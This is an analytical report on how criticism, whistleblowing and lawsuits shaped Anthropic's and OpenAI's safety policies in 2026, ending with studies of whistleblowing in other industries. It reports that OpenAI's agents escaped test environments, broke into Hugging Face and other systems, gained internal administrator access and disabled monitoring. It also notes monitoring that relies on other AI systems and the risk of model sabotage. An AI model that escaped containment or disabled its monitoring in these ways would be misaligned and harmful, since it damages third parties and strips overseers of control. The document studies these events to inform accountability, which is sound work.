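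Anthropic argued that people seeking weapons were more likely to jailbreak a model than to steal one. The standard would also apply to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, and Anthropic argued that its main worry with those models was sabotage by the model itself, which does not require a theft. Greenblatt had some sympathy with the first argument but rejected the second, because the same security would have to last until models reached the next threshold. By then they might be speeding up AI research about fivefold, which would give a less careful developer good reason to steal one.

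Greenblatt's most serious charge was that Anthropic might have been in breach of its own commitment before it changed the wording. Anthropic had promised to have ASL-3 security in place as soon as it could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If its protections already met the old wording, it had little reason to change the wording a week before the release. Greenblatt therefore suspected that they met only the new wording.

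He also listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have used temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. Or it might have decided that Opus 4 needed the standard only after 14 May, though this would have left very little time before the release. He did not think a short lapse would have been very dangerous. He was more concerned that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that there hadn't been one.

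Anthropic can't easily blame the timing on surprise. When it released its previous model, it recognised that a future one might need the standard, so it could have changed the wording months earlier.

Karnofsky, who had worked on the policy full time since January 2025, later gave Greenblatt's suspicion some support. In February 2026 he wrote that staff had understood the standard in different ways. Some thought it required stopping even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he believed Anthropic probably met that lower standard. On the stricter reading, the footnote therefore removed a requirement that the company would have struggled to meet.

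This makes a breach more plausible but does not prove one, since temporary restrictions could have covered the gap. Anthropic could clear up part of the question, without helping a thief, by publishing the date it decided Opus 4 needed the standard.

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete, also accused Anthropic of releasing Opus 4, which the company classified as risky, without meeting requirements it had previously promised to meet. One earlier promise fits this description. Anthropic had said it would define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying it added unnecessary complexity, so it was no longer in force when Opus 4 came out.

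### What version 3.0 did to the pause and to SL4

Under the older versions, Anthropic staff and outsiders generally understood that much stronger models would require protection against hackers working for states. If Anthropic could not provide it, the company would have to stop. Version 3.0 moved this level of security, roughly RAND's SL4, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and dropped the general pledge to pause.

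The old pledge always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic therefore used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if others did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and promises to go higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

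Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a model as capable as its own. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. Neither promise covers the situation that most worries people, in which several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless.

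Karnofsky led the rewrite and published a long defence of it. Anthropic's leaders thought they might well build models that needed state-proof security within two years, and he saw no way to achieve it in time without pausing, possibly for years, while competitors carried on. He also thought the pledge distorted the company's judgment. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold might halt the company, and he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable call, but he thought a rule that created so much pressure against honest findings was a bad one, even if everyone had resisted that pressure so far.

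The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic should admit it was not going to keep a promise, but he thought it had broken its word to people who had relied on the policy when deciding whether to support the company. There is good evidence that staff encouraged them to rely on it. In 2023 an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger says he was describing the policy's text and never claimed that it would not change. Another employee, Drake Thomas, has accepted that he and many colleagues made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and called this poor judgment.

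Mowshowitz also argued that a security team has a strong claim on money and staff when its failure could stop the company's next model, but that managers may put other work first if the team can only miss a public goal. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection, arguing that embarrassment and poor performance reviews are still strong incentives and that people work harder towards a target they can reach. He admitted he could not be sure the new goals would be as effective.

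GovAI cautiously sided with Anthropic. Its researchers disliked the update at first, but they had never thought the company was likely to pause, so they did not think the public had lost much protection. They preferred honesty about constraints to "commitments that won’t be followed in practice". But they feared that other companies would use Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own policies without publishing more about their risks in return.

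### Did the critics cause the rewrite?

Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, three months before Greenblatt's objection and nine months before Habryka's post, so critics did not start the effort. Thomas recalls that staff could read early discussions of something similar in January 2025. When Karnofsky told Habryka that the policy was probably too detailed, he had held that view for some time, and Habryka had at most given him another example.

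The post could still have affected the wording. Thomas says drafts close to the final text were widely visible inside Anthropic for at least three months before publication, which goes back to about when Habryka posted. But Anthropic removed the whole list of attackers rather than clarifying the disputed passage.

Habryka had suggested an exception for cloud providers. Anthropic's closest equivalent is now in the recommendations for models that can automate research, where it writes that companies bound by an industry-wide safety regime need not count as threats to one another's weights. This would exempt Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if such a regime existed and covered them.

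Anthropic's official reason for version 3.0 was competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This explains well why the company would want to drop the pledge, but it explains the February 2026 timing less well, since Karnofsky wrote that he had realised long before then that strong regulation was unlikely.

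Anthropic's official reason for the May 2025 footnote was that its view of the threat had changed. That may be sincere, since Karnofsky independently argued that protecting weights had taken too much attention from more ordinary security work. But the new view called for less protection just as the requirement took effect, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic adopted it because it was more accurate or because it was convenient.

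Infeasible targets explain more of the record than either of the other explanations. They explain why SL4 moved into the recommendations and, if Anthropic could not stop its own most trusted staff, why it added the footnote. Habryka had repeatedly told Anthropic employees that they could not keep out state-backed hackers, and he says almost all of them dismissed this. He turned out to be largely right. But Karnofsky seems to have reached the same conclusion by trying to plan for the next level, so Habryka may have had little influence.

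Outside readers did change later versions of the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that one threshold meant doubling the rate of AI progress, after some readers noticed that it could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. It also made clearer that it could pause even when the policy did not require it to. That month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports, a few weeks after GovAI had complained that the policy required such reviews only under narrow conditions. GovAI's criticism may have contributed to this change, but Karnofsky had already written in February that the requirement should ideally apply earlier and that a later version might change it.

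These edits required little of Anthropic. It described its most visible changes to security controls at the end of August 2026. Those changes came after the containment failures it had reported in July and a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing. No one has publicly traced a comparable change to Greenblatt's or Habryka's criticism, though a company might fix a weakness quietly rather than confirm that it existed.

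### Does scrutiny make promises vaguer?

Karnofsky's defence contains some direct evidence that criticising a company for loosening its policy can discourage ambitious commitments. He had always expected to revise the policy, and he was frustrated that many people saw any loosening as dishonourable. If he had seen future changes that way, he wrote, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy at the start.

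Criticism of broken promises can give companies an incentive to make vague ones. A hypothetical company that makes ten specific promises, and has a 90 per cent chance of keeping each, has about a 65 per cent chance of breaking at least one. If critics write only about the broken promise, the company looks worse than a rival that promised only "robust security", even if the company's security is much better.

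Mowshowitz answers that public anger was the only way to enforce the policy. No court would make Anthropic keep a voluntary promise to pause. If outsiders had agreed beforehand not to mind when the company broke it, the promise would have been very weak evidence of what the company would do.

Anthropic has also loosened a rule after finding a breach itself. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days later than its three-month interval allowed. It then extended the interval to six months, and concluded from this and similar lapses that its policies needed more flexibility. It reasonably argued that the short interval led to rushed tests. But if a company relaxes a rule whenever it admits to a small breach, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the rule was badly designed or just inconvenient.

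The current policy is more specific than the old one in some places. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals with dates, and Anthropic has met some of them early. For example, it planned to develop an internal method that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks for requests about chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April. Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result, but readers can at least see what it set out to do.

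The promise about stolen weights, by contrast, became harder to check. Habryka could pick an attacker from the list in version 2.2 and ask whether Anthropic would stop it. Anthropic now promises to maintain protections that include "a number of noteworthy security controls", and adds that the specifics may change. An outsider who does not know how strong the protections were cannot tell whether they have become weaker. The new promise may still be more honest, because Anthropic can probably keep it.

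The RSP is also harder for staff to use. An employee who thinks a cloud provider could take the weights can no longer point to a sentence in it that rules this out. GovAI notes that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, so anyone seeking SB 53's protection would probably need to find a broken promise in that framework. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the unredacted risk reports. The policy now guarantees these to at least 200 people, while the rest receive a lightly redacted version. However, Anthropic expanded its internal reporting channels early in 2026 and gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might breach the RSP.

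Anthropic could be specific about its present security without limiting its future choices. For example, it could say "we do not currently defend against the senior executives of our cloud providers." This would not commit the company to anything next year, so changing its plans would not break a promise. It would only need to correct the statement when it became untrue.

There is some evidence that publishing descriptions of safeguards influences a company's conduct. Karnofsky says that when colleagues proposed changes to the safeguards in Anthropic's May 2025 report, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. He found this pressure useful because it discouraged careless weakening without forbidding every change. The current risk reports could have the same effect on security if they are detailed enough for readers to notice when a control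 disappears.

### The November 2026 delay

Nine months after dropping its general pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model and usually needs the most computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, and said its purpose was to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

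Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He may have meant that no single event forced the decision, in which case the year's containment failures could still have made the company more cautious. His statement also doesn't rule out the influence of critics. METR had published its unfavourable review of Anthropic's risk report in October. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, the Future of Life Institute was criticising Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can build itself, as the company prepared to list on the stock market. The same summary reports that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP. The policy requires delays in some situations, so its activation could also have contributed.

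Amodei's broader reason is that AI is overtaking people in one field after another, and he thinks developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards the laws he wants. He calls this "pacing", a term Jasmine Wang coined at OpenAI before the company fired her.

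He also describes how reputation can change a company's behaviour. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The same pressure presumably works on Anthropic. If safety-minded engineers believed its critics, Anthropic would have more trouble hiring them, even if no executive ever changed course because of a particular post.

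Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Still, Anthropic has now voluntarily done a little of what it once promised to do under set conditions, and no training delay under that old pledge appears to have become public. In April, Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. This delay probably does not meet that test. If the security work is unfinished in January, Anthropic will have to extend the delay or start training anyway, and its decision will be better evidence of how much it prioritizes security.

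## Did warnings about OpenAI lead to reform or enforcement?

OpenAI has explained little about why it changed its security in 2026, so outsiders mostly have to infer the reasons from the timing. It made its largest reported changes in the eight weeks after 21 July, when it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Staff had been complaining about security for years by then, but state attorneys general and senators also took up the matter within weeks of the disclosure, so it is hard to tell which kind of pressure led to the changes.

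### What OpenAI changed after July

The Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that by early September "the companies", apparently OpenAI and Anthropic, had paused some evaluations to add monitoring. This closely matches what two employees had asked for months earlier, when they emailed executives about the monitoring of tests. The pauses could have lasted a day or a month, so it is unclear how much time OpenAI gave up.

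The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed its next model in early August after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what it called a critical threshold. Later that month, OpenAI said it would slow development while overhauling its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). These may be two stages of one decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, so the company may simply have been following its policy.

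The reassignment of engineers also dates from August. In the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried, two people said that Thibault Sottiaux, an executive who oversees product development, had taken charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. Only one of them said that Sottiaux had moved a quarter of the production engineers to this work. The size of the group is not public, so it is unclear how many engineers that was. It is also unclear whether they moved permanently or for a few weeks to clear a backlog.

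On 12 September, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, according to the letter from Korbak and colleagues. This would go well beyond the six days that METR and Redwood had spent on seven agreed questions. Evaluators who could search OpenAI's systems might find records they would not have known to request. But employees' access varies greatly, so how much evaluators could see would depend on which employees' access they were given. By 9 October, the company was still finalising contracts with assessors, and it had just fired METR's technical contact.

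#### The preparedness team and the safety committee

Another change worried critics. OpenAI's preparedness team judged whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

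Both sides describe separate leaders for separate risks, so they mostly disagree about the word "disbanded". The Next Web had raised the concern that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. Jain's role partly addresses that concern, but she was new to it. Her predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, had left in July as OpenAI moved safety back into its research organisation. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the preparedness team for about five months, moved to studying AI that improves itself.

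Under the new arrangement, specialists work beside the engineers and can get flaws fixed faster than if they wrote assessments elsewhere. But they may find it harder to object to a launch that their own team wants. The finding about the critical threshold suggests that risk assessment continued after the split, although the tests behind that finding may have started earlier.

OpenAI's safety committee has a firmer legal basis. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 after it signed a binding agreement with security commitments. These included an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item summarising Politico. The state therefore used its legal leverage to secure this commitment months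 before the attack. The committee did not prevent the attack, perhaps because it reviews models before release and has less influence over how researchers test them.

### What staff pressure obtained

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several AI companies published a petition. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later reached 1,171. About a third of these, 394, were from OpenAI.

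The petition Pacing the Frontier (2026) made a single request, addressed to the US government rather than OpenAI. It called for the government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development. The signatories feared that AI would soon speed up AI research beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They mentioned security only as one of the things society might need more time to develop.

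OpenAI's leaders partly supported the letter. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed it. OpenAI responded on X that the world might one day need to pace AI progress. Altman said something similar in a podcast interview, adding that people should not come to see such pacing as collusion between companies or regulatory capture, according to 凤凰网科技's *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026), which relays Business Insider. He had criticised a similar letter in 2023 for its lack of technical detail.

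The signatories thus obtained their employer's agreement in principle, which did not require it to do anything. The international effort they wanted does not appear to have begun by early December. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed, commented on the petition's website that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. OpenAI slowed its development within a month. This is some evidence that companies have more room to act alone than Gao thought, though slowing is much easier than stopping.

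In another dispute, OpenAI staff opposed the company's president, Greg Brockman, over his support for Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against candidates who want stricter regulation of AI. Brockman and his wife had promised the group $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff pressed OpenAI about the group in May, and that by the end of September Brockman had told them it was a "distraction" and that he had no plans to give the second $25 million.

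Lovely, who worked from internal Slack messages, credits employees with forcing Brockman to retreat. Yildirim describes an intense backlash, which may also have come from outside the company. The group still kept the first $25 million, and the midterm elections it was trying to influence were only five weeks away.

It was also an easier concession than the ones security staff wanted. Brockman could make it alone, it saved him money, and it delayed no products. The employees who asked for better monitoring of tests were asking executives to risk delaying a release.

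### California's lawsuit

State officials acted quickly after the disclosure. By 4 August, 15 attorneys general had told Altman to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). That wording probably covers the two employees' emails about monitoring. The group also demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama, a member of the group, opened its own investigation later in August.

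In May, a coalition of more than 50 organisations had already urged Bonta to revisit his 2025 agreement with OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026). But the coalition was concerned about OpenAI's charitable mission and relied on evidence from the Musk trial. Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. He served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

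#### The allegations

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the state's case. The state's lawyers make the allegations "on information and belief", meaning they believe the allegations are true but have not yet proved them.

The state's first claim is that OpenAI deceived customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that OpenAI instead broke its own internal policies, removed safeguards from models during experiments, and continued despite evidence that it could not contain the models. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show that such statements were likely to mislead people, but not that OpenAI intended to mislead them.

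The state also alleges that the attack was foreseeable because, in the weeks before it, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If an executive read an alert and did nothing, that would support the state's claim that OpenAI acted knowingly, whereas an alert that nobody read would be evidence of poor monitoring but not of recklessness. According to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta wrote in a newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", a phrase that leaves out the possibility that the company missed them.

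According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including code databases, public information websites and a foreign government's health data, and gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The state says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How alarming that is depends on what OpenAI counted, since eighty agents that each opened a forbidden web page would be a much smaller problem than eighty attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

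Finally, the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. Less than seven weeks passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, which is a short time to collect and review many documents. That could excuse an incomplete response, but not a refusal. The state learned the figure of 80 from OpenAI, so the company was not withholding everything.

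#### OpenAI's answer and the remedies

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with Bonta's office. In the remarks Boone quotes, Pusateri neither disputes nor explains the 80 losses of control.

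He is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic had also tested models without cyber safeguards and lost control of some of them. This is a decent answer to the claim that OpenAI was unusually reckless, but not to the claim that it misled people, which depends on what OpenAI told them about its own tests.

Bonta asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people lost, and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), he also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. OpenAI takes in that much in about five minutes, based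 on The Next Web's figure of more than $40 billion in annual revenue. If the judge instead counted one violation for each person the company had misled, and it had misled a million people, the penalties would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

An order to change its practices could therefore matter more to OpenAI than a fine. The state seeks such an order through its other claim, that the company is a public nuisance. A public nuisance is a condition that harms or endangers the community at large. California courts accepted this theory against makers of lead paint in 2017, but a judge rejected it against opioid makers in 2021, so it is far from certain to succeed here.

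A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and asks for no damages. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

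The California case could also make companies less candid. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that its agents had disabled monitoring, and a later research report in which OpenAI found more capable models harder to supervise. Lawyers might advise companies to publish less. If companies do, whistleblowers and subpoenas will matter more, because much of what outsiders know about these incidents came from voluntary disclosures.

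### Congress and Jacob Coxon's resignation

In August, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, demanding answers about agents that had escaped their developers' control. In September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, 10 September). Hawley led a subcommittee hearing on 30 September, but Altman declined his invitation to appear.

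Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Senator Hawley's plan for a bill that would make companies pay for the damage their AI agents do. The plan put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Liu reports that senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. Neither the plan nor the debate appears to have led to a federal law by early December.

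Outside experts brought some of the insiders' concerns to Congress. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups have testified that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This testimony supports the general worry in the two employees' emails, but it is not evidence about the particular tests they had in mind.

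The most widely read warning of the year came from Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI. On 8 September, he announced on X that he was resigning. He objected to unsafe development practices and thought people were underestimating what AI could do (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

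Coxon's letter drew more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says it united three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, which a decade of hearings had failed to do. That probably overstates the letter's effect, because senators from both parties had already introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Hugging Face attack had made AI a pressing subject in Washington before Coxon resigned.

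Coxon does not appear to have testified to Congress. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported on 5 October that he would testify that day before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked AI whistleblowers to come forward.

Coxon's letter was a general warning about where AI development was heading. The two OpenAI employees named a specific weakness in one company's tests, which was much more useful to an executive. But a general warning is easier for the public to understand and for politicians to quote, and Coxon could publish his without revealing anything confidential.

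### Which pressure explains which change?

The table gives the most likely cause of each change and the evidence that could confirm or overturn that judgment.

| Change in 2026 | Likeliest cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the preparedness team's work, late July | Streamlining before a stock-market listing | A reorganisation plan from before the attack |
| Slower model development, August | The attack, together with OpenAI's own test results | When executives first considered a delay, and whether they cited the Preparedness Framework |
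| Move of engineers to security, August | The attack, with staff warnings perhaps guiding the work | The date of the order and the engineers' first tasks |
| Pause in some evaluations, by September | The attack | Messages from the executives who had earlier put speed first |
| Promise of access for evaluators, 12 September | The attack and the political pressure after it | Drafts from before Hawley's investigation became public |
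| Brockman's retreat, September | Pressure from staff, with some from outside | His private explanation to colleagues |
| Higher bug bounties, early November | Reports from outside researchers | Whether OpenAI planned the increase before their reports |
| California's lawsuit, November | The attack | Whether staff had contacted Bonta's office before July |

The case that the attack was the main cause is strongest for the engineers' reassignment. Staff had been complaining about security since before ChatGPT launched, which was about 45 months before the reassignment. If complaints alone had caused it, and it was equally likely in any of those months, the chance of it falling in the first full month after the attack was only about 2 per cent. The real chance is somewhat higher, because complaints may have grown as the models improved. Publicity from the Reuters report can't explain the reassignment,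 because the report didn't come out until November.

But other events around the same time could also explain the reassignment. On July 25, the Hacktron researchers used an employee's account to reach OpenAI's main code repository, which staff had long said was too open. The attorneys general sent their letter about a week later. A list of the reassigned engineers' first tasks would help distinguish these explanations. If they began by restricting staff access to code, they were probably responding to Hacktron or to the old complaints. Work on the network controls around test environments would suggest a response to the attack, and work on keeping logs for investigators would suggest a response to the legal threat.

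The paused evaluations are the clearest example of a warning that was right but not enough. OpenAI's executives had heard the argument for more monitoring, but they accepted a delay only after the attack. The warning may still have helped, because they already knew what to fix when the attack happened.

Legal pressure probably had less influence on the August changes. OpenAI made them about three months before California sued. By then, the 15 states had demanded transparency and told OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama opened its investigation only after OpenAI had said it would slow development. OpenAI may still have expected lawsuits, and a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to fix a weakness that could cost investors money. That motive could also explain why OpenAI acted so quickly, but it was already planning to sell shares before the attack.

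It is harder to tell whether warnings contributed to California's lawsuit. In the introduction to the complaint, the state quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". That is a forecast about AI in general, so it does little to support the claim that OpenAI knew its test environment was weak. The two employees' emails would be much better evidence, and the state could ask the court to make OpenAI hand them over. An employee may also have helped Bonta's office privately. The public might never find out, because California exempts reports made under its AI whistleblower law from public-records requests.

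## What do studies of other industries show about whistleblowing and disclosure?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced an attack by its own agents, a break-in by security researchers and legal threats within a few weeks, so we can't tell from its history how much effect each one had. Researchers who study accounting fraud, workplace safety and software flaws have far more cases to compare. None of the studies below covers AI security, and most compare companies that also differ in other ways.

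### Who exposes corporate fraud, and does money help?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, left out those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management. Employees exposed 17 per cent of these, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

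The study credited only whoever started the chain of events. In the case of the energy company Enron, it credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who is the best-known Enron whistleblower.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Such rewards are much more likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. A gap remained after they allowed for regulation and for how many layers of management companies in each industry had. Frivolous lawsuits were also less common in health care, so the rewards don't seem to have attracted many baseless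 claims.

The main weakness is that the sample has only 27 employee whistleblowers. The published percentages imply that fewer than ten of them worked in health care, and the result would look much weaker if three of those had stayed silent. The sample also excludes undiscovered frauds.

Lee's University of Chicago dissertation has a stronger design. Between 1987 and 2010, some states passed False Claims Acts that offered rewards to people who reported fraud involving state pension funds' investments. A company became exposed to such a law if the state's pension fund owned its shares, and Lee compared exposed companies with companies that were not exposed. Exposure reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 per cent. This suggests that rewards can deter managers even if nobody claims one. But states chose when to pass these laws, and a local scandal could have both prompted a new law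 and made managers more careful.

Of the employee whistleblowers whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82 per cent said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. More than a third of all employee whistleblowers in the study hid their identity. Three who had won rewards received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but such cases took five to ten years. The researchers found no evidence that the whistleblower protections Congress passed in 2002 had made employees more likely to come forward, although their data ended only two years later.

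### What companies do after an employee reports

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) examined 317 public companies whose employees had complained of retaliation to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2003 and 2010. OSHA is the US workplace-safety regulator, and it also handles retaliation complaints under other laws. For at least two years after the year of the complaint, these companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies. Wilde's explanation, in Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, is that managers who know about a complaint expect regulators to look at them more closely.

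The sample includes only whistleblowers who later complained of retaliation. As POGO points out in *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct*, it misses everyone else, including employees whose managers listened. The complaints also vary in quality. Lee and Qin of the University of Melbourne studied whistleblowers' allegations to regulators and separated substantiated ones from frivolous ones. Accused companies paid higher audit fees either way, but their auditors were more likely to fault their internal controls when the allegation was substantiated.

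Part of the improvement may have happened even without the complaints, because employees are most likely to complain when misconduct is unusually bad, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one. Comparing similar companies reduces this problem but may not remove it.

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) found that companies paid higher penalties and guilty executives served longer prison sentences when whistleblowers were involved. This may be because whistleblowers supplied better evidence, or because they were more willing to come forward in the worst cases.

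Most whistleblowing reports never reach a regulator. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies and found that those whose staff used the reporting system more went on to have less legal trouble. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, an increase of one standard deviation in use, a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with 3.8 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1 per cent less in settlements.

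The link between more reports and fewer lawsuits is only a correlation. Good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, in which case the reports themselves would do little to prevent lawsuits. According to NAVEX's *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting*, companies with more reports were also more profitable and productive, which fits that explanation. NAVEX supplied the data and sells reporting systems, so it had an interest in the result, although the researchers came from universities.

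Still, the study suggests that a large number of reports is not necessarily a bad sign. If a board receives 40 security concerns in a quarter rather than four, the company may have worse security, or its staff may report more because they expect a response.

### Does publicity encourage other employees?

*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) has the best causal evidence among these studies. OSHA issued a press release about a safety violation if the penalty was above a cutoff. This let Heese and Leonelli compare counties where a violation led to a press release with counties in the same state where the penalty was below the cutoff. They used 554 press releases from 2003 to 2023 and more than a million tips.

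After a press release, tips about other workplaces in the same county and industry rose by about 15 per cent. OSHA inspections rose by about 14 per cent, and recorded violations and penalties by 21 per cent. But the 554 press releases produced only about 400 extra tips in total, fewer than one each, and the effect disappeared after about six months. One weakness is that penalties above the cutoff are usually for worse violations, which might frighten nearby workers even without a press release. However, tips had followed similar trends in both groups of counties beforehand.

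The increase came mainly after press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme or were covered by news outlets. It was also concentrated in states where more workers belonged to unions, which suggests that publicity does little for people who still fear retaliation.

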